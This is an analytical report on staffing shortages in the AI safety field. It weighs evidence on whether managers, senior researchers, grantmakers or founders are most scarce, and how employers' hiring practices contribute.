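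Topaz and colleagues call generalists the "binding constraint" but avoid saying that generalists have more impact than researchers. A binding constraint is a bottleneck, so the term already implies a comparison. The two positions are consistent if the term refers to the next person hired and the comparison they avoid is about research as a whole. A hospital needs its surgeons more than its schedulers, but if operating theatres are empty because nobody has booked the patients, it should hire a scheduler next.

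They also refer readers to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, who describes a different multiplier. Her *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* compares doing useful work yourself with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend is better if such friends are easy enough to persuade and your own work wouldn't have been exceptional. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60 per cent listed something Bergal's team funded among the four main influences on their careers. The funder ran the survey and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, so the figure may be too high. The survey is evidence that recruiting programmes change careers, but doesn't show that organisations lack managers. Successful recruiting could even make managers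 scarcer, because every new researcher needs one.

### What leaders report

In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who run AI safety organisations whom their organisations would hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. The published summary, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, lists four kinds of people whom employers struggle to hire: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Only the first clearly concerns organisation-scaling work. The summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how many leaders named chiefs of staff. Barnes (2025) republished the findings in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, also without figures.

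The 2026 career review makes a much stronger claim. 80,000 Hours writes that in two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, and it later calls these posts the most important bottleneck to growth. The review doesn't name the grantmaker, say how many people answered or print either ranking, and neither ranking seems to be public elsewhere. It also doesn't say whether the 80,000 Hours survey is the one from 2025. The leaders may well have given these answers, but outsiders can't check whether operations came first by a wide margin or narrowly beat policy.

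Kidd gives a broader list of shortages in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, including research managers, executives, founders, fieldbuilders and communicators. Kidd thinks that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a big difference even with little direct experience of AI. But on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described the field's best opportunity as finding "amplifiers", who manage people and have some technical knowledge, like technical programme managers in a software company. That category came from a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers about their technical teams, so it is better evidence that research managers are scarce than that finance directors are.

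In the summer of 2022, money was plentiful and funders backed many new programmes, but MATS was one of the few that survived. Kidd attributes this partly to its human resources department and its policy for keeping participants safe, which some other programmes saw as needless restrictions. Kidd thinks it mattered more that MATS studied how its main funder judged research and set up a committee of the same kind of experts to choose its mentors. Both explanations fit the idea that money lasts longer in a well-organised programme. However, MATS had also taken no money from FTX, so it lost no funding when the exchange collapsed that November.

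Topaz and colleagues base their account on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often receive hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people with the necessary mission alignment, context and general competence. They don't name the employers because they hadn't asked them for permission to publish results, and they don't say how many hiring rounds the zero-to-five range covers.

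Their choice of posts also affects the result. The non-research posts were mainly ones that required more context than an introductory BlueDot course provides, which is bound to reduce the number of qualified applicants. Whether employers really need that context is a separate dispute. Topaz and colleagues accept that experienced outsiders can usually do hard ops, so the shortage they describe doesn't extend to payroll or accounting. They also published the figures while announcing a residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the gap, although they presumably created the residency because they believed the gap was real.

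The size of the gap depends partly on who counts as a generalist. Topaz and colleagues' definition includes founders, grantmakers, communications staff and people who combine operations with cybersecurity expertise. A category that broad could easily have the field's largest shortage even if chief operating officers were no harder to find than senior engineers.

Other interviewers have heard different answers. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they mostly lacked people who care about AI risk and can lead work without supervision. The examples were engineers and leaders in research, communications and policy. This partly supports the case for managers, since research and engineering leads often manage people, but none of the examples was an operations role. In 23 interviews by MATS, the main shortage was of senior researchers who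 could supervise junior ones.

Experiences of hiring vary even within operations. A leader at a small, established research group told the interviewers for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* that hiring operations staff was not one of the group's main problems, because a personal referral had solved its latest difficulty. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they handled in a year were in or close to operations. Both could be right if growing organisations have most of the vacancies.

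The supporters of this view are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Topaz and colleagues cite 80,000 Hours, which relays what Kidd says. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, MATS and Constellation. Zurek reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in AI safety, and warns that most of the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. The review's evidence that senior operators are especially scarce comes from unpublished data and interviews, and Zurek found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders. These insiders have seen more hiring rounds than almost anyone else, so their agreement is some evidence for the view, but they may be describing many of the same rounds.

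### What employers advertise

Job adverts provide a check that doesn't depend on leaders' memories. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 adverts from 540 organisations for work in AI safety and security. The board tags each advert with the main skills required, often more than one, so the percentages below add up to more than 100. Leadership posts are those with words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title.

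| Skill | All 3,654 adverts | 349 leadership adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy | 12.2% (since June 2024) | 27.2% |

Until mid-2024 the operations tag also covered strategy, and without the strategy posts the overall share for operations might be nearer 15 per cent. The board also includes 645 adverts from large AI companies, which have their own administrative departments. But research is just as prominent in the 440 adverts from nonprofits. It appears on 47 per cent of them, while only 7 per cent combine management with operations.

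On these figures, employers advertise for research skills more than any others, but they are much more likely to seek management or operations skills when advertising for leaders than in adverts overall. Some of the difference is expected, because a search for titles such as "director of operations" will find operations posts. The low figure for research among leadership adverts is more informative, but leaders may still need technical knowledge, since the tags cover only the most important skills.

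Adverts show which roles employers want to fill, but not how hard those roles are to fill. A research post with 50 good applicants and an operations post that stays open for a year each count as one advert. Organisations may also fill senior posts privately, so many of the jobs that matter most to this argument would not appear on the board. To measure scarcity directly, someone would have to record how long each post stayed open, how many applicants met the requirements and how often employers gave up on filling a post.

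### Why the field trains more researchers

The clearest evidence of an imbalance is in training. Topaz and colleagues count 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the field's full-time staff in September 2025. They found only seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 fellows in total. The research total is partly an extrapolation from data up to late 2024, and they count a place on a remote programme the same as a place at MATS.

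The figure of 300 overstates the training available for organisation-scaling work. The seven programmes are for journalists, founders of nonprofits and of companies, policy staff in Washington and in Brussels, communicators, and organisers of university groups. None mainly trains operations managers, recruiters or research managers. Topaz and colleagues estimate that existing programmes produce only five to ten fieldbuilding generalists a year who then get jobs.

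Organisations need more researchers than managers, so some imbalance in training is sensible. The job board has two to three research adverts for every operations advert, but there are about seven or eight research fellows for every non-research fellow. Training therefore seems to favour research much more strongly than hiring does, although the comparison is imperfect because employers can recruit accountants and event managers from other industries.

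The existing workforce may not be so lopsided. Topaz and colleagues describe it as a few hundred people in non-research roles and a few thousand researchers, which is hard to reconcile with a count of about 1,100 full-time staff unless they are including many academics and fellows. If 300 of those 1,100 work outside research, there is already one such person for every two or three researchers. The invented group of 40 in the previous section ended up with a similar ratio. In that case, the field might be short of experienced managers but not of non-research staff overall.

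Aspiring researchers have an established series of steps to follow. They can take a BlueDot course, learn technical skills at the ARENA bootcamp, try a supervised project through the remote programme SPAR, and then apply to MATS. Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but applicants can see what to try next. MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The usual route for a generalist is to run a strong university group and hope that a fieldbuilding organisation notices them.

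Researchers can also prove their ability more easily. Kidd told Into AI Safety that a researcher can seek funding with an excellent paper and a reference from a leading figure, while founders have no comparable standard path. Managers have the same difficulty because people outside the organisation rarely see their work.

Status and pay also draw people towards research. In most companies and political parties, Zurek observes, people compete to become leaders because leaders have more prestige and money. In AI safety, someone who founds or leads an organisation often gets little more prestige or money than a technical researcher, despite taking on more risk. The 80,000 Hours guide *Building the field of AI safety* lists lower median pay than in technical roles as a drawback of fieldbuilding. Even the organisers of university AI safety groups, who already run events and recruit people, mostly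 study computer science or something similar and hope to become researchers.

Beginners can also practise research more safely than operations. A fellow whose three-month project fails has mostly lost time, but if a trainee mishandles a colleague's visa application, the colleague could lose their job. Topaz and colleagues say that organisations won't give critical operational work to untested junior people, who then have no way to prove themselves.

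As a result, many people reach management through research. People who don't get into a research fellowship miss the context, contacts and proof of commitment it provides, as well as the training. Zurek suspects that many current leaders of AI safety nonprofits started as researchers, and doubts this is best, because a great researcher is unlikely to be an equally great manager. Some employers, however, would rather teach a researcher to manage people than teach a manager enough of the science to judge which projects deserve priority.

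More training would help with only part of the shortage. 80,000 Hours mainly wants people who have already helped an organisation grow, while Topaz and colleagues want to train ambitious people near the start of their careers. According to Zurek, employers looking for senior operators mostly find juniors who share their mission and experienced people who don't. A three-month programme can give a junior person context, contacts and a first project to show employers, but they would still need years of practice before running operations for a hundred-person organisation.

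## The case that something else limits growth more

Besides managers, the main candidates for the scarcest people in AI safety are senior researchers who can supervise others, grantmakers who decide where philanthropic money goes, and founders who start new organisations. As with managers, most of the evidence about these groups comes from people who train them, employ them or belong to them.

### Senior researchers

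In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Teichman concluded that many talented junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Teichman summarised impressions and gave no counts, and the interviews covered technical research much better than policy.

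The time that good supervision takes limits how many junior researchers an organisation can take on. Suppose a senior researcher spends four hours a week with each junior, discussing results and deciding what to try next. Three juniors take 12 hours of a 40-hour week, but eight take 32, which leaves one day for the senior's own research. If the senior takes on more, each junior gets less attention and may spend months on a bad question. An organisation with five senior researchers who can each supervise four people therefore has room for about 20 juniors, however much money it has.

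Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. They also rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues, because a poor hire would use up supervision they can't spare. Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or did well only because a mentor was watching closely. This caution makes sense for each organisation but can prolong the shortage, since juniors need supervision to become senior researchers.

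Teichman describes "research taste" as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. It means picking promising questions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. But some large organisations were limited by internal rules on headcount rather than by supervision, and couldn't hire more people even though they clearly had room for them.

MATS had asked similar questions in early 2024, partly to check a common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, drew on 31 interviews and sorted people into three types. *Connectors* develop original ideas about what to study and link theory with experiments. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from each one what to try next. *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful researchers, but are best at communicating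 and at managing people and projects. Employers wanted different types depending on their size:

| Organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small groups had formed around one Connector's ideas. They wanted people to test those ideas, and had little use for a second Connector with different ones. Their founders could usually handle the management themselves. Once organisations reached about 20 staff, they strongly needed Amplifiers. Some of these organisations had noticed that applicants with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromising, so they preferred good collaborators who knew the field reasonably well.

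yams and colleagues judged the claim about research leaders to be only partly accurate. It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original insight. This supports the case for managers at the size where founders can no longer manage everyone, but it gives a group of six little reason to hire one.

In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators and increasingly wanted Amplifiers. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. A good supervisor needs some of a Connector's judgement and some of an Amplifier's skill with people, which may be why supervisors are so hard to find. MATS places junior researchers with these employers, so it is well placed to notice a shortage of supervisors but less likely to hear when an organisation lacks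 a finance director.

### Grantmakers

Zurek cites a rough estimate by Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they gave away $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

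The best evidence for this shortage of grantmakers comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants. Mendel thought each dollar still did about as much good. If good projects had been scarcer than grantmakers, the larger team would probably have had to fund worse ones. However, the team was judging its own grants, and many of the projects were too new to have succeeded or failed.

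Grantmakers can also create projects that nobody would otherwise have proposed. For example, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a more ambitious project. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

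Mendel was the last candidate left when Coefficient Giving offered him the job, so he thinks nobody would have filled it if he had refused. The organisation wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. It could lower its standards, but it fears gradual, long-term harm from doing so. Mendel admits keeping them may be the wrong choice.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal doubted that the money had to wait. He named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

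Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may have unmet needs because it wants money from other funders, because its extra projects are less valuable than its existing ones, or because nobody has had time to reassess it since its last grant. Most of the new staff's time would go into deciding what the field lacks and finding people to provide it, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. These points explain why existing organisations can't absorb everything, but Muehlhauser also concedes that some useful grants to them are waiting for review.

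Oliver Habryka of the discussion forum LessWrong thinks that professional grantmaking is itself part of the problem. He told Chen (2026), in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that professional grantmakers have too little direct experience of the work they fund. He was planning a system in which advisers list organisations in the order they would fund them, and a donor can see where another $1 million would go before deciding whether to give it. He hoped to start with a round of about $10 million and then run one every quarter. If this works, donors may need fewer full-time grantmakers, although someone must still judge the applications.

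### Founders

Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to employ it. He had recently started an organisation himself, and he concluded that more people should do the same. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications to mentor at MATS were rising by 50 per cent a year, but the number of researchers at work was rising by only 25 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, the field would be six times as large in eight years. Kidd also considers making it 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would require growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year.

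Funders also want founders because some work has no organisation to do it. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving listed examples including technology to verify international AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and policy advice in countries the field has neglected. A funder can fill these gaps by giving an existing organisation more money only if that organisation wants to change what it does. Coefficient Giving therefore sometimes plans a project, looks for a founder, and tries to persuade them to take its money.

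One argument in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* is that someone who joins an existing organisation contributes only the difference between them and the next-best applicant, whereas all of a new organisation's work may depend on its founder. This replaceability argument favours founders too much if another person would have started something similar a year later, or if the new organisation takes its staff from others that were using them well.

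Another commenter pointed out that large organisations can already absorb many people, so anyone who wants the field to grow could join one and help it recruit. Kidd replied that a great founder would still achieve more by starting a new research organisation or training programme. A third person thought that founders should work on problems that everyone else is neglecting, and saw little point in a fifth company that tests AI models. On that view, it makes sense to scale an organisation when a known method works and to found one when a problem is neglected.

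Expanding an existing organisation and starting new ones also require different people. Suppose a funder wants 40 more researchers in the field. If one existing organisation hires them all, it needs about six more managers, assuming each can manage seven people, but the funder has only one proposal to assess. If the funder instead starts eight groups of five, their founders can do most of the managing, but the funder must find eight founders and assess eight proposals, and somebody must set up eight payrolls. Any groups that succeed will need managers later.

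Several incubators help people start organisations. Catalyze Impact helped launch 11 in a pilot programme over the winter of 2024–25. One was Wiser Human, whose two founders study how well different safeguards can control advanced AI. Constellation will host three to six founding teams in Berkeley from January 2027. It accepts founders who have already chosen what to build, and says that at this stage the right colleagues and candid feedback are scarcer than money. It gives them desks, introductions and help with hiring, but no back-office operations support.

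Austin Chen has started another incubator, Surplus, for software projects. He told Habryka that when money is plentiful, organisations, projects, people and good ideas are scarce. Chen often meets recent students who want to help distribute the coming money, and thinks they should start projects that could use it. Habryka likes Chen's plan but has advised about two dozen other people against starting incubators, usually because they had never done valuable work in the area themselves.

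Inexperience is a problem for founders too. A commenter on Kidd's article warned that founders must constantly decide what is worth doing, without a mentor and often without learning whether they were right. The commenter struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If organisations do need such a co-founder to succeed, the supply of good founders depends heavily on the supply of senior people, and each senior researcher who quits to found an organisation may leave several juniors without a supervisor.

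Zurek looked for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. The articles on the subject relied on anecdotes and general reasoning, and she knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage of promising applicants. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen organisations each year, and that perhaps only a handful do much good. AI safety may already have enough potential founders but too little help for them. Kidd, who also wants more founders, describes his own article as mostly "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

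### How the shortages are connected

These shortages overlap with the shortage of managers and operators. A senior researcher who spends four hours a week with each junior could supervise twice as many in the same time if a research manager took over two of those hours by planning the project and reading early drafts. The senior would still have to judge which questions matter, so hiring research managers reduces the need for senior researchers but doesn't remove it.

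Grantmakers depend on other staff in a similar way. When a large grant at Coefficient Giving raises both technical and organisational questions, Mendel often works with a generalist colleague who checks, for example, whether the grantee has a healthy board. This leaves him more time to think about the research. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving was also looking for recruiters to help its grantmakers find founders. Such a recruiter could ease the shortages of both grantmakers and founders, two of those that supposedly limit growth more.

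Management can also limit how many grantmakers a funder hires. Muehlhauser wrote that people straight out of university had done well in some grantmaking jobs, but that his organisation could hire only so many before it needed more experienced managers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* programme tries to increase the supply by having fellows help investigate grants and plan new organisations, but those fellows need supervision too.

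An organisation can therefore be short of two kinds of people at once. Imagine a research group in which each senior researcher can supervise four juniors and each operations manager can support eight. With two senior researchers and one operations manager, it has room for eight juniors. Hiring only a third senior researcher would not make room for more, because the operations manager is already supporting eight. Hiring only a second operations manager would not help either, because both senior researchers are fully occupied. Hiring both would make room for four more juniors. The group's research director and chief executive could therefore correctly report serious shortages in different jobs.

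Most organisations are more flexible than this, because senior researchers can arrange some visas and managers can review some project plans. To allow for that, suppose a group's output is proportional to *S*^0.6 × *M*^0.2, where *S* is the number of senior researchers and *M* is the number of managers. Then 1 per cent more senior researchers would raise output by about 0.6 per cent, while 1 per cent more managers would raise it by about 0.2 per cent. If the group has 12 senior researchers and three managers, another senior researcher would add 4.9 per cent to output and another manager 5.9 per cent. It should therefore hire the manager, even though its output depends more on research. Once it has four managers, a fifth would add only 4.6 per cent, so the next hire should be a senior researcher.

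Nobody knows the real exponents, and they surely differ between a funder and a research group. Leaders' answers are a weak substitute. Barnes's summary of answers from 38 leaders lists chiefs of staff among the people who are hard to find, but not senior researchers, grantmakers or founders. The omission of senior researchers is some evidence against the MATS account. The omission of grantmakers and founders means little, because few organisations employ grantmakers and almost none advertise for a founder.

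To rank the shortages properly, someone would have to follow similar organisations that made different hires and compare their results a year or two later. The comparison could cover the number of juniors trained and good projects finished for research groups, and the number of grants assessed and their outcomes for funders. Mendel's figures come closest, but they show only what happened when one team hired more people, not whether a chief of staff would have achieved more than the last grantmaker it hired.

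## The case that organisations' own hiring creates the shortage

Leaders who say that managers are scarce are counting only the managers they would hire. Some candidates, and a few people inside the field, think this explains much of the shortage. They say that plenty of people outside AI safety could run a growing organisation, but that employers reject them for lacking context, fill posts through people they already know, and offer jobs whose pay, status or location puts many of them off.

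If 200 people apply to be head of operations, perhaps 30 have helped to run a growing organisation, 20 know AI safety well, and three meet both descriptions. An employer who insists on both has three candidates and will say that good people are very hard to find, while one who is willing to teach AI safety after hiring has 30. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports zero to five qualified applicants per post, a figure that could easily come from a pool of applicants like this. Whether employers should insist on both depends largely on how long it takes to learn about AI safety and what a new manager would get wrong in the meantime.

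### A candidate's complaint

In 2022 an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience, who had led teams of more than 20, explained why many of these jobs don't attract good applicants. Within a few months, people had repeatedly encouraged the manager to apply for posts such as chief operating officer or chief of staff at effective altruist organisations, but many didn't seem worth applying for. In some adverts, setting up processes made up more than half of the job. Others described the job as freeing the existing leaders to think about strategy, which sounded to the manager like doing whatever those leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that the new person would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because that person wasn't technical.

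The manager also thought employers worried too much about shared beliefs. Some interviews felt like tests of doctrine. The manager had heard of finalists who were committed members of the movement being called the "wildcard" because they had never worked at an effective altruist organisation. An employer who sees such a person as a gamble is unlikely to look seriously at someone from a hospital or a software company. But an outsider who doubts some of the movement's ideas about the distant future might push a theoretical team to show results within five years, and might get on better with civil servants. The manager advised employers to work out what their leaders were bad at before writing the advert, and afterwards to check where in the process outsiders had dropped out.

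One person who helped to hire for such posts disagreed with most of this. He said that everyone in a small organisation does some repetitive work, and that he had spoken to about 60 applicants for a training course himself. Hiring someone who refuses such work causes serious problems, he thought, so employers may deliberately make the job sound duller than it is. He valued advice from experienced outsiders, but found that they often had strong opinions that made less sense once you knew the organisation's aims. He would hire an experienced outsider only if they could accept being overruled quite often.

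He gave the example of whether to encourage staff to work at weekends. Another reader pointed out that this is two questions. Someone who has managed many teams can predict what weekend work will do to people after a year or two. A leader who thinks the next three years will decide everything might accept that damage, while one who is planning for 20 years wouldn't. The experienced manager and the leader could make a good decision together if each recognises what the other knows. The anonymous manager doubted that many young leaders would do so, because they had rarely worked anywhere else.

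Low pay and status make the problem worse. Nathan (2021), in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, noted that people with these skills often choose firms like McKinsey or Google, which pay better and are more prestigious. People who care about the mission mind this less, so a charity can hire some it could not otherwise attract. Mission alignment therefore partly substitutes for salary, and an employer that paid more might be able to demand less of it. But Nathan also wrote that effective altruist organisations had successfully hired operations staff from outside the movement, partly because so few members had, for example, several years of experience in nonprofit finance.

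### What employers said in 2026

In 2026, two people trying to enter AI safety as generalists contacted about 20 organisations to ask how they hired. Twelve replied. The pair held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer, so their findings come from about seven people, mostly senior staff at fieldbuilding and governance organisations.

Almost all of these people said or implied that they usually found generalists through a personal connection, such as a departing colleague's recommendation or a conversation at a conference. Open hiring rounds had often brought few applications, or many from people who knew little about the field. Language models had made this worse, because applying now takes so little effort that an application no longer shows real interest. This gives employers even more reason to rely on a friend's opinion.

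The employers also disagreed about what they wanted. Some put mission alignment first, because a new colleague can learn about AI safety but probably won't start to care about it. Others put professional skill first, because they thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects had already shown enough commitment. The same experienced applicant could therefore be a strong candidate at one organisation and fail the first stage at another, without learning why.

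Some hiring managers seemed to mistake familiarity with the field for mission alignment. A hospital administrator may be very worried about AI but not know the phrases people in the field use to express that worry. An interviewer who listens for those phrases will think the administrator is less committed than someone who has picked them up from a year of socialising in the field, even if that person cares much less. Operations work tests avoid some of this problem because they measure what a person can do, and the employers came closer to agreeing on the value of these tests than on anything else.

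Hiring insiders also caused problems. One participant described operations staff with no background in operations, who needed extra training and had to have their work corrected. Another described researchers who had become managers out of duty and were learning the job from courses and AI tools. The best example in favour of hiring outsiders was a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, hired by one organisation to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough within weeks and, according to the participant, made the organisation much more effective. For operations posts, the participant who had done the most hiring favoured people from other nonprofits, who already understood grants, legal compliance and working for a mission.

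The interviewers described their findings as directional. They had spoken to too few technical organisations, and admitted that their own difficulty in finding work made them more likely to see a problem. They had started out wanting to create a fellowship for generalists. They also accepted that a difficult, informal route might select determined people effectively, or that the problem might disappear as the field grows. The senior outsider is only one success, reported by someone pleased with the result, and there is no matching count of outsiders who failed.

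### How much hiring happens in private

Referrals matter most when an employer never advertises the post. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) guessed that 30 to 50 per cent of paid posts in the movement go to people hired outside open rounds. Some came from a short list of people the employer already knew, and others had started as volunteers or contractors. In a comment on the article, Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than 80 per cent of senior hires are made without a public advert, compared with about 20 per cent of junior ones. If that is roughly right, an experienced manager who only watches job boards will miss most suitable posts.

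These are impressions rather than counts, and not everyone shares them. One of the people behind the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists, thought that employers advertised most vacant generalist posts and that most applicants didn't meet the requirements. People may disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind, since many generalist posts are junior.

Employers have practical reasons to hire in private. An open round takes a lot of staff time, about 100 hours per hire in the hypothetical research group described earlier, and a recommendation from a trusted colleague saves most of it. gergo adds that employers dread dismissing someone, partly because funders may see a dismissal as a sign of bad management. But each time an employer hires from the same few hundred acquaintances, outsiders lose a chance to become known, and the pool of known candidates doesn't grow.

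Age may also count against experienced people. gergo expects many employers to prefer someone younger who knows the field, rather than risk long arguments with an older colleague about which dangers matter most. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller commented that he had often met prejudice against older people in effective altruism, and pressure to hold left-leaning views. Patrick Gruban disagreed. He had just turned 50 and works at Successif, a charity that helps experienced professionals move into AI safety. He had needed to learn how people in the field talk, but found them open to his ideas when he was open to theirs. He did think some organisations end up hiring people very like their founders.

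### Why employers ask for context

Employers reply that knowledge of AI safety affects ordinary management decisions. 80,000 Hours points out that some teams believe humanity could go extinct within ten years, or that their work may mainly benefit future digital minds. Such a team may reasonably spend its reserves quickly, publish before a report is perfect, or refuse a large donation that would damage its independence, even though these decisions would seem reckless at another charity. A manager who doesn't understand the reasons for them will keep trying to correct them, or will copy them where those reasons don't apply.

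This matters most for senior staff who stand in for leaders. If a journalist calls while the chief executive is on a plane, the chief of staff has to decide whether to talk and what to say. In a small organisation, even a programme manager may make a strategic choice every week, such as which applicants to admit or which speakers to invite. 80,000 Hours adds that people work better and are happier with colleagues who share their purpose.

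A senior professional who had taken several introductory courses gave a good answer to part of this. She said that someone managing the development of a training course can hire an expert to write the content and look after the budget, deadlines and quality without being an expert. If a researcher is in charge instead, the content may be excellent but the course may arrive three months late. But a non-expert manager can do the job only when the expert decisions can be separated from the others. Choosing which 20 of 400 applicants should attend the course is an expert decision, and it largely determines whether the course does any good.

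Employers also say they don't have time to teach people. Suppose a new head of operations needs five hours a week with a senior colleague for three months. That is 65 hours, less than the 100 hours another hiring round would take, and the organisation would have a head of operations in the meantime. On this estimate, teaching a capable outsider looks better than continuing to search. The comparison changes if only the chief executive can do the teaching, if it takes a year, or if the new person makes an expensive mistake while learning. Some organisations now spread the work of teaching by running reading groups, sending new staff to conferences and giving them mentors.

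Chris Leong, who used to run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that outsiders could reach a useful level in weeks. He thought it would take a lot of individual mentoring, which he suspected almost nobody provides, or teaching materials that don't yet exist. People in the field have very different worldviews, and he had once wrongly thought he understood them because he could list the main points. An employer who is easily satisfied may likewise overestimate how well a new colleague understands them.

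Leong was more worried about promotion. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but an ambitious operations manager will expect to join the leadership eventually. If they never understand the strategy, the organisation must either hold them back, which creates resentment, or promote them into a job they will do badly. Another organisation might also hire them for a leadership job because they have several years in AI safety on their CV. Leong admitted that he had little management experience. His argument is also weaker for an organisation that expects the next three years to be its most important, because few people hired now would reach the leadership in that time.

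An applicant can understand the field's ideas without using its jargon. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, commented on gergo's article that he cared whether applicants had thought seriously about the possibility of AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but not whether they knew phrases such as "takeoff speed", which means how quickly that might happen. He had tried to hire more widely because he thought the field recruited too many insiders. gergo's own list of useful context is much longer, and includes more than 20 terms, several books, the history of the movement and the motives of its best-known critics.

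The need for shared values should also fall as an organisation grows. Nathan compares the first employee of a three-person start-up, who must believe in the product, with a new recruit at Goldman Sachs, whom the bank expects to be there for the money. One person changes the culture of a group of four far more than that of a group of 400. Larger organisations also hire more specialists, who can do their jobs with less context.

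Many AI safety organisations are too small to benefit much from this, and those that are growing fast may benefit less than their size suggests. If an organisation grows from 40 to 80 staff in a year, 40 newcomers who all misunderstand its purpose could change it completely, even though each has little influence alone. It might therefore hire outsiders for half of the new posts but have experienced insiders manage them. Small organisations could instead share a specialist, for example by each paying an experienced finance director for one day a week.

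### How much context each job needs

80,000 Hours has given candidates two rather different messages. In its 2026 career review, it looks for deep knowledge of AI safety in the people who will scale organisations. But in its 2025 survey of 38 leaders, several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough context for jobs outside technical research to applicants who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience.

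Those answers probably concern more junior jobs. An events coordinator with two years' experience can ask a colleague about strategy, but a chief operating officer often has to answer such questions. The career review also acknowledges that well-defined jobs, such as setting up an IT system, need less context, and it encourages experienced people to apply before they feel like experts. Even so, an applicant who reads the survey may reasonably expect a course to be enough, and then be confused when a senior post requires much more.

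The table lists the main jobs in an order based on gergo's judgements, 80,000 Hours' advice and what employers said in the 2026 interviews. The exact order is a matter of opinion.

| Job | Context needed at the start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, accounting, IT | Very little | The work is similar in any charity, and mistakes are fairly easy to see |
| Event logistics, publicity | Some | Colleagues can choose the guests and check the claims |
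| Relations with governments and companies | Some | Outside experience and contacts are the main qualification |
| Research management | Disputed | Some employers think a good project manager can learn it in weeks; others think they would struggle |
| Recruiting, selecting fellows, raising money within the field | A lot | The person must judge people or arguments by the field's standards |
| Chief operating officer, chief of staff, grantmaker | Most | The person makes decisions on the leaders' behalf |

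gergo lists operations among the jobs that need less context, but middle and upper management among those that need more. A director of operations does both, which may be why people disagree so much about the role. Grantmaking is a clearer case. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy, commented that someone from venture capital could have excellent skills for it but would still have to know the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies and who else was funding them. In his view, learning this can take much longer than learning the main ideas.

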